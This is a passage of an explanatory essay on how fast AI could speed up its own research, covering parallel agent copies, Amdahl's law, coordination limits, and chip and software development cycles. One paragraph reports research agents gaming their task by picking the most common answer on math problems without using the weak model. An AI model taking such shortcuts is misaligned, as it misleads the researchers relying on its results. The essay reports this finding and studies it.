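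A developer can even copy an AI researcher in the middle of a project. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) does this with agents that have become stuck on one kind of solution. The method splits the agent into several branches, each with all the files and results so far, lets them work separately for a while and continues from the best one. On thirteen long research and engineering tasks, it consistently beat agents that worked without branching and used the same compute. A human team can't turn one person with a month's experience of a problem into several. But the branches did not inherit the agent's conversation history, so a fresh start on old results may be more useful than an exact copy of the stuck agent.

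Some writers expect a closer kind of sharing. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions Geoffrey Hinton's idea that thousands of copies could form "hive minds", in which every copy knows whatever one of them learns. For now, a copy passes on what it learns by writing a note or a piece of code for the others to read, unless the developer retrains the model.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built a small research team this way at Anthropic. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, posting findings to a shared forum and exchanging code. The agents had to train a strong model using only the unreliable judgements of a weaker one. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, while two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning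 earlier methods. The agents worked a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the compute for their experiments.

### Expert at what?

Nine copies can therefore work as a research team, at least on a problem that can be scored automatically. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a larger Claude model with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On mathematics problems, for example, they found that the most common answer was often correct and that they could pick it without using the weak model.

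Later results are stronger. In *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours for the same task. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were developed on. Still, eight hours is a short time for research, and the agents again had benchmarks to aim at.

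On other work, current models fall short of the expert level that the estimates in the millions assume. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Running the model a million times may produce a lucky success, but that is not equivalent to having a million people who can do the task. They also suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. This supports the sceptic's case for today's models, but it also means that better copies could add more than a headcount implies.

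### A hundred Einsteins

Copies of an excellent researcher would still share that researcher's blind spots. Trammell imagines that every copy of Claude Fable 5 is as clever as Einstein. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other about it.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. When N agents answer the same question, and ρ measures how closely their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones, the group is worth

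N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. In teams of thirty that answered hard multiple-choice questions, ρ was about 0.88 between agents from the same family of models. Thirty such agents are worth 1.13 independent ones, and 350,000 are worth 1.14.

The formula applies to agents that all answer the same question, like a panel of judges. Workers mostly do different tasks, and two copies that fix different bugs lose nothing by thinking alike. Thinking alike is a problem when researchers check each other's results or look for a new idea after the obvious ones have failed.

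Mixing models from different companies may help less than hoped. In the Ringelmann study, agents from different families still agreed at 0.83. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The problem may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models.

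How much this hurts depends on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5 percent, because the models that failed tended to choose the same wrong answer. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *AgentFugue* (2026) had a similar result with copies of one model that shared a memory while they searched the web. At least one copy found the right answer more often than the system selected it, and the benefit to each copy levelled off at about five copies. Right answers are often easier to recognise in AI research, because an experiment can pick out the one good idea among many bad ones.

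Somebody still has to have the good idea. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected fifty answers to open-ended requests from each of 25 models, and found that different models often produced nearly the same thing. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of this similarity arises because all the answers respond to the same request. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open how serious it is, but changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

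Without instructions about where to begin, the nine Claude agents at Anthropic also soon converged on a few approaches. When Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different starting direction, the agents kept exploring, improved faster and ended with a better score. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) traces the loss of variety mainly to how agents influence each other rather than to the model itself. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found less duplication when agents had different personas and ran on different models.

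Giving copies different instructions is therefore an easy way to solve part of the problem, but it cannot produce an idea that is beyond the model. Trammell thinks developers will eventually go further and train copies to think differently from one another. Neural networks are much easier to reshape than brains, so he expects AI teams to become more varied than human ones. He says they are currently much less varied, and he calls this a severe limitation.

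### Copies and experiments share the same chips

If finding the good ideas takes experiments, the copies need chips for those experiments too. In the example of 350,000 copies, running the model uses every chip from the training run, leaving none to train its successor. The estimate by Chan and colleagues covers only the compute for running models. Much of that compute now serves customers, and a company that moved all of it to research would lose most of its income.

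Digital researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and used 44 percent of it to run models. The rest, equal to about 600,000 chips, went to training and experiments. If OpenAI had, say, 2,000 human researchers, each would have about 300 chips for testing ideas, while seven million digital workers would have less than a tenth of a chip each.

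## How much faster does research go with more researchers?

A thousand times as many researchers would make less than a thousand times the progress, even with all the chips they wanted for experiments. Some would repeat others' work, and many would spend much of their time explaining things to each other. They would also be held up by steps that have to be done one after another.

### Steps that have to wait

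A thousand people can add a thousand separate pairs of numbers in the time that one person needs for a single pair. They are no help with a calculation in which every line needs the answer to the line before. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how much such serial steps limit a machine with many processors, and the same arithmetic applies to people. If a share s of a job is serial and N workers divide the rest evenly, the job goes faster by a factor of

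1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Under Amdahl's law, the serial part of a job, meaning the steps that must be done one after another, limits how much extra workers can speed it up. Suppose a job takes one person 100 days, and 10 of those days are serial. A thousand workers can finish the other 90 days of work in about two hours, but the whole job still takes slightly more than 10 days, so it goes only 9.9 times as fast. Adding more workers, even a million, could not get it below 10 days.

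In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the law to science. If AI did 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, research as a whole would go only about 65 percent faster. He calls this analysis simplistic, since it assumes that the bottlenecks keep their share of the work. Researchers held up by one step would presumably look for a way around it, perhaps by simulating an experiment instead of running it. The economist Benjamin Jones allows for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, where AI's effect on a field depends on how strong the bottlenecks are, what share of tasks AI performs, and how well it performs them.

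### Work done twice

Amdahl's law assumes that workers never duplicate each other's efforts. Economists usually allow for duplication with an exponent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives the standard equation, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent β describes how ideas become harder to find as technology advances. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, and a thousand times as many researchers give about 32 times the pace.

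| Workers, compared with now | Speed-up if 10% of the work is serial | Pace if λ = 0.3 | Pace if λ = 0.5 | Pace if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 4.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 7.9 | 32 | 178 |
| 1,000,000 times | 10 | 63 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

(The second column compares a group with one worker.) The power law gives small groups the smaller speedup of the two if λ is 0.5 or less, but it sets no limit on how fast research can go with enough researchers.

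Nobody knows λ very well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 and explains why the number is hard to estimate. When a growing field produces less per researcher, people may be duplicating work or the remaining ideas may be harder, and the historical record shows only the combined effect. The paper also suggests that λ may not stay constant. A growing population of AI researchers could first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving later researchers with work that is harder to divide. A value measured on today's research might then be too high for a workforce of millions.

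### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is now called Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of those who already understand the project. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows roughly with the square of the team's size, from 45 pairs among ten people to 499,500 among a thousand.

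Copies of an AI model need little onboarding to a project, but they still have to keep track of each other. According to *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), several studies have found that the gains from adding agents level off or reverse as teams grow, and attribute this to redundant output, limited diversity, and coordination overhead.

How fast communication time grows with team size depends on how the team is organised. In a simple model from *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), each line of communication takes 1 percent of an agent's time. If everyone talks to everyone, an agent in a team of 101 has no time left for work. If messages pass only up and down a hierarchy, the average agent spends less than 2 percent of its time communicating, however large the team, although an agent at the centre may still have more messages than it can handle.

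Zarov and colleagues then measured how much time teams spend on coordination. They trained a language model to work as a small company, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others. Coordination took 12 percent of working time with one hire and 30 percent with eight, which is close to what the hierarchical model predicts. The best-scoring large teams spent 15 to 20 percent of their time on coordination, and teams that spent much more or much less did worse.

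### Ten times faster or ten times more?

Someone who thinks ten times as fast finishes every step in a tenth of the time, including the serial ones. In the 100-day example, ten ordinary workers need 19 days, while one worker at ten times the speed needs 10. The difference is larger under the power law, where ten times as many researchers speed up a field by a factor of only 3.2 if λ is 0.5. If the same researchers all became ten times as fast instead, they would do ten years of thinking in one, with no extra duplication or meetings.

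A developer who can run 350,000 copies at human speed might therefore do better to run 35,000 copies at ten times that speed. If λ is 0.5, the larger group does research about 590 times as fast as a single researcher, and the smaller group about 1,900 times as fast.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes the same distinction. It defines "serial labor acceleration" as how many times faster a company's staff would have to do everything, including meetings, to match the benefit they get from AI. Growing the company by the same factor would help much less.

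All this assumes that experiments speed up too. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent several weeks searching for better neural-network designs. About 90 percent of that time went on training networks or waiting in a queue for chips. By Amdahl's law, an agent that thought ten times as fast would have finished only about 10 percent sooner, and an infinitely fast one would hardly have improved on that. But this was one agent working on one problem, and more chips might have shortened the queue. An agent could also use the time to plan its next experiments more carefully, and so need fewer of them.

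Redwood Research's own guess is less extreme. It puts the pace of AI research at speed^0.55 × compute^0.45, where speed is how fast the staff work and compute is what they have for experiments. Staff who worked four times as fast with the same chips would make progress about 2.15 times as fast. The exponents are rough, and changing the one on speed to 0.3 or 0.7 would change that result to 1.5 or 2.6. With the exponent at 0.55, staff who worked ten times as fast would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, because the limit on experiments would cancel most of the gain from faster thinking.

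### Trammell's ceiling

The power law sets no limit on the pace of progress, so it implies, oddly, that a large enough team of researchers could double a technology's performance in a few hours. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the usual models of an intelligence explosion are wrong to allow this.

Trammell starts by distinguishing production from research. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can repeat what it already does. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work produces another copy of the same paper, which is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if somebody can divide the research into different tasks, have people do them at the same time and combine the results.

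He illustrates this with a robot factory whose engineers want to speed up production. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and they will probably need several rounds of this to get a better factory. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but they would have to build the simulator first.

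His model therefore includes a parallelization limit as a separate input. Research effort beyond what present tools can organise adds nothing until better tools raise the limit.

What happens next depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, it never holds anything back, and the usual models are right about whether an explosion occurs.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
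- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the growth does not keep accelerating.

Progress can still be very rapid in the last case, with a technology doubling every six months instead of every two years. But an explosion in the economists' sense requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, and a limit that rises at a steady rate prevents that.

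Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. The first is that experiments have serial depth. A training run is a long chain of calculations in which each step uses the result of the one before. More chips let a company do more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. A company also couldn't skip the chain by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

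His other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers need a million plans that don't overlap, and then have to learn from each other's results. If copies could one day share what they know directly instead of writing notes, coordination would become much easier, but the experiments would take just as long.

Trammell thinks automation will greatly accelerate research with or without the limit, and he does not claim that the limit will prevent or even delay an explosion. He believes that ways of organising research improved fast enough in the past that the main shortage was of researchers. If he is right, we can learn little about the limit from historical growth rates, because research rarely ran into it. Those growth rates are also the main evidence for expecting an explosion, and they come from a period when the number of researchers never jumped a thousandfold.

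He proposes to measure the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much larger a group could grow before that happens. In the longer paper behind his report, he also suggests checking whether past improvements to an algorithm could have been discovered in any order. If so, a larger team could have found them all at once, but it would have had to wait if each one worked only because of those before it.

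He has in mind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, notes that the contest's long record of human contributions helps in estimating how much effort each gain took. In a later analysis, METR (2026) estimates very roughly that each further 1 percent improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. In its preliminary runs, AI agents were better value than human labour only for budgets somewhere below $3,000.

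### Tests with more agents

The experiments so far are much smaller than the one Trammell wants. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, at Meta, set one to eight agents to work on 30 machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. Each agent had its own chip. A central program kept the solutions found so far and handed them out for further improvement. The scores show the average percentage of competitors that the system beat:

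| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Going from one agent to four helped a lot, but going from four to eight made no clear difference, given a standard error of about 3.5 points on each score. Eight agents working for three hours did at least as well as one agent working for a day, with the same total of 24 agent-hours. Dividing the work eight ways therefore took an eighth of the time with no measurable loss, so the levelling off doesn't necessarily show a limit on parallel work. A likely reason for it is that the contests get harder near the top, where the remaining competitors are the best ones. Trammell warns against confusing this kind of difficulty with crowding.

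The gains also depended on sharing earlier solutions. When the eight agents could not see these and started from scratch each time, they improved quickly for some hours and then stalled at about the level a single agent reached alone.

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat one agent on three of four tasks, by 21 percent on a programming contest. They did no better than one agent at improving the training of a small language model, a task close to the one Trammell proposes. On most tasks, the agents' progress slowed as their working histories grew longer. Letting them communicate did not prevent this, and having them drop their histories and start again helped more. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents did best when they had different roles as well as access to each other's results. The code they wrote for AI chips ran with 1.9 to 27.5 percent less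 delay than code from agents that worked independently.

The experiment by Zarov and colleagues comes closest of these to measuring λ. The number of lines of code a team wrote rose with the number of hired agents to the power 0.41, so eight agents wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks, where many approaches can work, and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification. However, lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and the count of agents leaves out the chief executive, who also writes code. Because of this omission, the exponent would have been about 0.73 instead of 1 even if every agent had contributed equally.

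Their comparison of times may be more informative. A single agent required to write as much text as a whole team reached similar scores but took about three times as long. With λ = 0.5, nine workers would finish three times as fast as one, which fits this result. The match may be a coincidence, though, and some teams hired fewer than the full eight.

The task made a large difference. On a set of professional tasks, scores rose steadily from 21 percent for one agent to 37 percent for a team with eight hires. On hard mathematical proofs, they rose from 24 percent to 45 percent with up to four hires, then fell back to 39 percent with eight. On one set of difficult programming problems, the largest team did worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found an even wider spread. Compared with one agent, teams did up to 80.8 percent better on financial questions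 that they could split into parts, and up to 70 percent worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last.

Some evidence suggests that better methods can raise the limit. Zarov and colleagues trained a model to work within a company structure, and it improved on 12 of 16 benchmarks. When they gave the same structure to two models without that training, scores fell on 12 of 16. During training, the model learned to appoint lead engineers, whose share of hires in software projects rose from 1 percent to 11 percent. Evans and colleagues point out that social scientists have studied team size and hierarchy for a century, but AI developers have used almost none of this work. Coordination can also take up little of the text that agents process. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), which tested teams of up to 15 workers, the coordinating agent used at most about half a percent of all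 the text, compared with 8 to 11 percent in a rival system. Physical experiments can also run side by side if there is enough equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own robot, and adding more of these pairs greatly shortened the time needed to teach the robots a task.

None of these teams had more than about 15 members, so extending any of these curves to millions of copies is guesswork. OpenAI's group of 10,000 agents shows that a much larger team can succeed on a hard problem, but we don't know whether 1,000 agents would have taken ten times as long or only twice as long.

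### The limit applies to people too

Sceptics can use all this against the idea of a workforce of copies, but it also makes their demand that one machine outdo a whole research community easier to meet. Human researchers also duplicate work, attend meetings and wait for results, so ten thousand of them achieve much less than ten thousand times what one could. If λ were 0.5 all the way down to a single researcher, they would work at only 100 times the pace of one person, and a machine would need to think 100 times as fast as a person to keep up with them, rather than 10,000 times. That figure is probably too low, because no single person has the range of knowledge that a research field needs, and the machine would still have to wait for its experiments.

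The same exponent reduces how much the copies would speed up research, though the gain is still important. Adding 350,000 of them to a company with 2,000 researchers would multiply its workforce by 176. Its research would go about 13 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and less than five times as fast if λ is 0.3. At 13 times the speed, the company would make a year's progress in four weeks, if it could coordinate so many copies and run experiments fast enough to keep up with them.

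## How long does it take to improve the hardware?

Thousands of AIs working as researchers could probably design a better chip sooner than human engineers can. But factories still have to make the chips, and companies have to install them in data centres with enough electricity to run them. Much of this is physical work that takes months or years however fast the designers think. The sceptic's claim that improvements take calendar time is therefore most convincing for hardware.

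### From an idea to a working data centre

Engineers start with a chip's architecture, which sets what calculations the chip will do and how data will move between its parts. They write code that describes the circuits, then turn it into a layout that fixes the position of every component and wire. Along the way they verify the design, mostly by simulation, because a mistake that reaches the factory can delay the chip by months. They then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called "tape-out".

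Everything before tape-out is design work, which better thinking could shorten. Designing a custom chip from scratch typically takes one and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*.

Most of the work after tape-out is physical. The factory builds the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon, and machines then package each chip with its memory. Engineers test the first samples and correct faults before volume production starts.

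OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how long these stages take in a fast project. It runs trained models but isn't designed to train new ones, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI (2026) counts nine months from initial design to tape-out. By late August 2026 its engineers had been testing samples for about three months, and the company planned to install the first systems by the end of the year. Most of the production should come at the end of 2027. These dates imply roughly the following timeline:

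| Stage | Rough length | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and early planning | 7 months | Mostly organising people |
| Architecture, circuit design and verification | 9 months | Design |
| Making and packaging the first samples | 6 months | Physical |
| Testing, corrections and first installations | 7 months | Both |
| Production and installation in volume | 12 months | Physical |
| Total | 41 months | |

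TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Jalapeño, already had factories that could produce it. Building a new factory takes years. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about three and a half years from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. A new factory also needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones.

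Data centres can go up faster if some of the work is already done. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI fitted out its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, in an existing factory building. But Shan and colleagues report that connecting to the electricity grid repeatedly takes longer than making the chips or putting up the building. Some companies therefore install gas turbines on the site, as xAI has done at Colossus 2, where the grid connection lags far behind. A company with enough money can sometimes shorten the times in the table by working around a physical delay.

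### If design took no time at all

Suppose a new generation of hardware takes four years, with two years of design followed by two years of manufacturing and construction. If AI made the design instantaneous, the cycle would still take two years. Amdahl's law applies here too, so even a much smarter AI would not shorten the cycle further unless it also found a way to speed up manufacturing and construction.

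For Jalapeño, removing all 16 months before tape-out would cut the total from 41 months to 25, making the project about 1.6 times as fast. If the testing stage also took no time, 18 months would remain, and the project would be about 2.3 times as fast.

Hardware could get more than twice as good even if the cycle only halves, because a cleverer designer might improve on the last chip by far more than a human would. Companies also overlap their projects. OpenAI was already deep in development of its second chip in August 2026, before it had installed the first. A company that starts a new design every year can have a new chip every year, even if each takes four years to arrive. But the full delay matters for self-improvement, because an AI that needs the new chips cannot start helping until they work.

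### Why Intel did not explode

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam describes large companies as superhuman intelligences that already work on improving themselves. His example of Intel is a real-world test of the hardware loop. Each generation of Intel's processors ran better design software, which helped tens of thousands of people design the next.

The doubling time in Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, stayed roughly constant. If a loop of this kind were enough for an intelligence explosion, each doubling should have come sooner than the last. Naam includes even the people who improved lithography and metallurgy in the community that a machine would have to outdo. He expects the first AI cleverer than a person to get good job offers rather than take over the world.

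For decades, Intel used better computers to make better computers, and progress stayed steady. HPCwire's *Moore's Law* (2016) describes a simulation that needed 20,000 processor cores for about a day to calculate ten points on the curve relating a device's current to its voltage. It argues that Moore's law could not have continued without supercomputers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had answered an earlier version of this argument in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 without any of the knowledge behind them. He guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones, because the engineers' thinking limited the pace and their brains did not improve with each chip.

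Yudkowsky's guess about the old computers may be wrong. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and HPCwire's account suggests the same. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could have connected many old machines and spent more money. But even if faster computers were essential, they did not make the engineers think faster. They may only have kept progress steady as chips became more complicated, and the industry also needed more and more researchers.

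Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers themselves were software running on the chips they designed. The first doubling in computer speed would take 18 months. The engineers would then think twice as fast, so the second doubling would take nine months, the third four and a half, and so on. If y is the time the engineers have experienced, t is calendar time, and computer speed grows as e^y, then dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at a finite time C, though physical limits would stop the process before then.

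For the calculation to work, the factories have to speed up along with the engineers, and Yudkowsky assumed that they would, with faster robots and sensors. But suppose that nine of the original 18 months are thinking and the other nine are manufacturing that never gets faster. The table shows how many months have passed after each number of doublings, if engineers move to faster chips only when a doubling is complete:

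| Doublings in chip speed | Human engineers | Engineers and factories speed up | Only the engineers speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 36 | 27 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 90 | 35 | 62 |
| 10 | 180 | 36 | 108 |

If only the engineers speed up, the time per doubling falls towards nine months but never below it, so progress levels off at twice its original speed.

Yudkowsky called his scenario unrealistic, partly because it includes faster minds but not cleverer ones. Robin Hanson objected that it also leaves out the usual ingredients of even simple growth models. The thought experiment still shows why Intel's history is weak evidence about AI. Better chips have long helped run better design tools, but people still had to do most of the thinking. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about the software loop, where AI could do a growing share of the work of producing its successor.

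Hertling agrees with Naam that an AI would not race ahead within weeks. But he notes that 20 years of steady progress under Moore's law could make the first AI in his scenario up to 10,000 times as fast, if the gains went towards speed rather than cheaper copies.

### AI as a chip engineer

AI already does some of the thinking that Intel's engineers had to do. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, half the usual time or less. In *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI credits AI with helping the team explore possible designs and test them more quickly. Reusing earlier work also helped. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom, OpenAI's partner on the chip, reuses much of its circuitry from one custom chip to the next.

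Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that, by OpenAI's measurements, AI also improved one multiplier circuit by 56 percent over a human design. The gains were smaller for larger parts, with AI reducing the area of the units that do most of the chip's calculations by 8 to 10 percent.

AI can also shorten the work after the first samples arrive, when engineers write programs that use the new chip well. OpenAI reports that, with AI's help, its team got three models outside the original plan running at high performance within two months. For selected parts of one of these models, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts.

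Other companies have used AI for narrower tasks for years. Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to place blocks of circuitry, has produced layouts for three generations of the company's AI chips, according to *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* from Tom's Hardware. Engineers have also used an AI tool from the design-software company Synopsys on more than 100 chips that went into production.

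Some newer systems can invent parts of a design. Researchers at Berkeley used one called ArchAgent to find a better rule for deciding which data a processor should keep in its fast memory. In two days, it found a rule that beat the best earlier one by 5.3 percent on a set of Google's workloads. On an older test that researchers had already worked on heavily, it took 18 days to find a 0.9 percent improvement. Tom's Hardware quotes one of the researchers as saying people still provided a lot of guidance.

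A few projects have tried to automate almost the whole design. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes a system that turned a 219-word specification into a processor layout in 12 hours. The processor's performance was close to that of a cheap Intel processor from 2011, and its makers had tested it only in simulation. Architect Labs says its AI produced a more ambitious chip, Redwood, in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. According to Tom's Hardware, no factory had made Redwood when the company announced it in August 2026. The design ran on a reprogrammable chip, and its claimed efficiency was a projection.

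The three main makers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, now sell AI agents that can carry out many design steps in a row. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) points out that the advertised speed-ups come from the companies or their customers and often measure different things. For example, Empyrean, a Chinese competitor, says its agent cut a layout task from four weeks to one.

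AI has therefore begun to shorten the design half of the cycle, though people still decide what the most advanced chips should be. None of these examples involves a factory producing chips faster.

### Better chips and more chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) splits the hardware loop into two parts. In one, AI designs better chips, which existing factories can make. In the other, AI and robots produce more chips by mining raw materials and building and running new factories.

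Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but need about 12 months to make as many chips as the world already has. They based the 12-month figure on how quickly Nvidia's sales had been doubling. At that rate, a year of making chips twice as good as the old ones would triple the world's compute, while another year of making the old chips would only double it. Chips ten times as good would match the existing stock's compute in about five weeks. A big enough improvement could therefore make up for much of the manufacturing delay, although adapting factories to a new technology can take many months.

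Better chips can also ease the power shortage. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI's main limit is electricity for its data centres, rather than money or floor space. In OpenAI's tests on three public models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's earlier Blackwell systems. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system, a fairer comparison, does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a Blackwell system did in 2025. Replacing old chips with new ones can give a data centre several times its old capacity without a new power line.

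Chip research has also had large returns. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that each doubling of total effort on hardware research has led to about five doublings in the calculations a dollar buys. They attribute about three of the five to human thinking. After several rough adjustments, including one for approaching physical limits, they still expect more than one doubling of chip performance for each doubling of thinking. If AI did all the thinking, each improvement in chips could come faster than the last. They put the chance of this at about 65 percent, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

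These returns are compatible with Intel's steady progress. Better processors did not give Intel more engineers, so people still had to do most of the thinking. If better chips could run more AI engineers, each improvement would directly increase the engineering work available to design the next chips, which is the main input to further progress.

Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration higher for factories, at about 80 percent. If robots could do all the work, twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones, and any improvement in robot technology would make growth accelerate. But factories would take time to build, and good robots would have to exist first.

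There are reasons to expect a faster hardware loop to come after a software loop, if it comes at all. AI companies have detailed records of their own software work and can test much of it automatically. Chip engineers often learn from experienced colleagues, so less of their knowledge is available for training AI, and some of their experiments need real materials and machines. Automating chip production would also require robots that can do many kinds of physical work. But Davidson and colleagues estimate that once a hardware loop was running, better chip technology could eventually multiply the compute available for AI by about a million, and making more chips on Earth could multiply it by another 100,000.

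### The chips that already exist

An intelligence explosion may not need to wait for new hardware if Chan and colleagues are right that a leading developer's existing chips could run millions of AI researchers.

The number of AI workers could also grow without more chips, because better software lets each chip do more work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the compute available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. Together, those trends would let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the number could still grow tenfold a year, as long as software kept improving at the same rate. It might not, because developers made those gains while their compute for training and experiments was also growing.

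If the AI workforce grew tenfold a year, it would be a hundred times larger in two years. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Jalapeño will have taken about three and a half years to go from its first engineers to volume production.

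## How long does it take to improve the software?

Improving software takes calendar time, even though it doesn't require a new factory. Engineers may have to change large, complicated programs, and they may then have to train a new model before anyone benefits from the change.

### From an idea to a working model

Most improvements start as tests on small models, and the quickest tests take minutes. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that Trammell wants to use to measure the limits of parallel research, the best entries train a small language model in under three minutes.

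If a change helps, researchers test it on larger models, which can take days or weeks, depending partly on how many chips are free. The developer then combines the changes that passed these tests and starts pretraining, the main training run on text prediction. Pretraining is usually the longest step, and Chan and colleagues note that it can take three months or more.

The next stage is further training, which Nathan Lambert, who has trained several openly available models, describes as messy in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. Developers train many versions in small steps, and sometimes merge them, to add new abilities without damaging old ones. Some improvements come by luck, as when Lambert's team found that a small set of examples about following instructions also made their model better at mathematics.

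Before release, the company tests the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, which often takes weeks. Self-improvement depends on when the company's own researchers start using the model, which can be before the public release. Companies could also delay this use on purpose. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants them to wait before they let a new frontier model help develop its successor.

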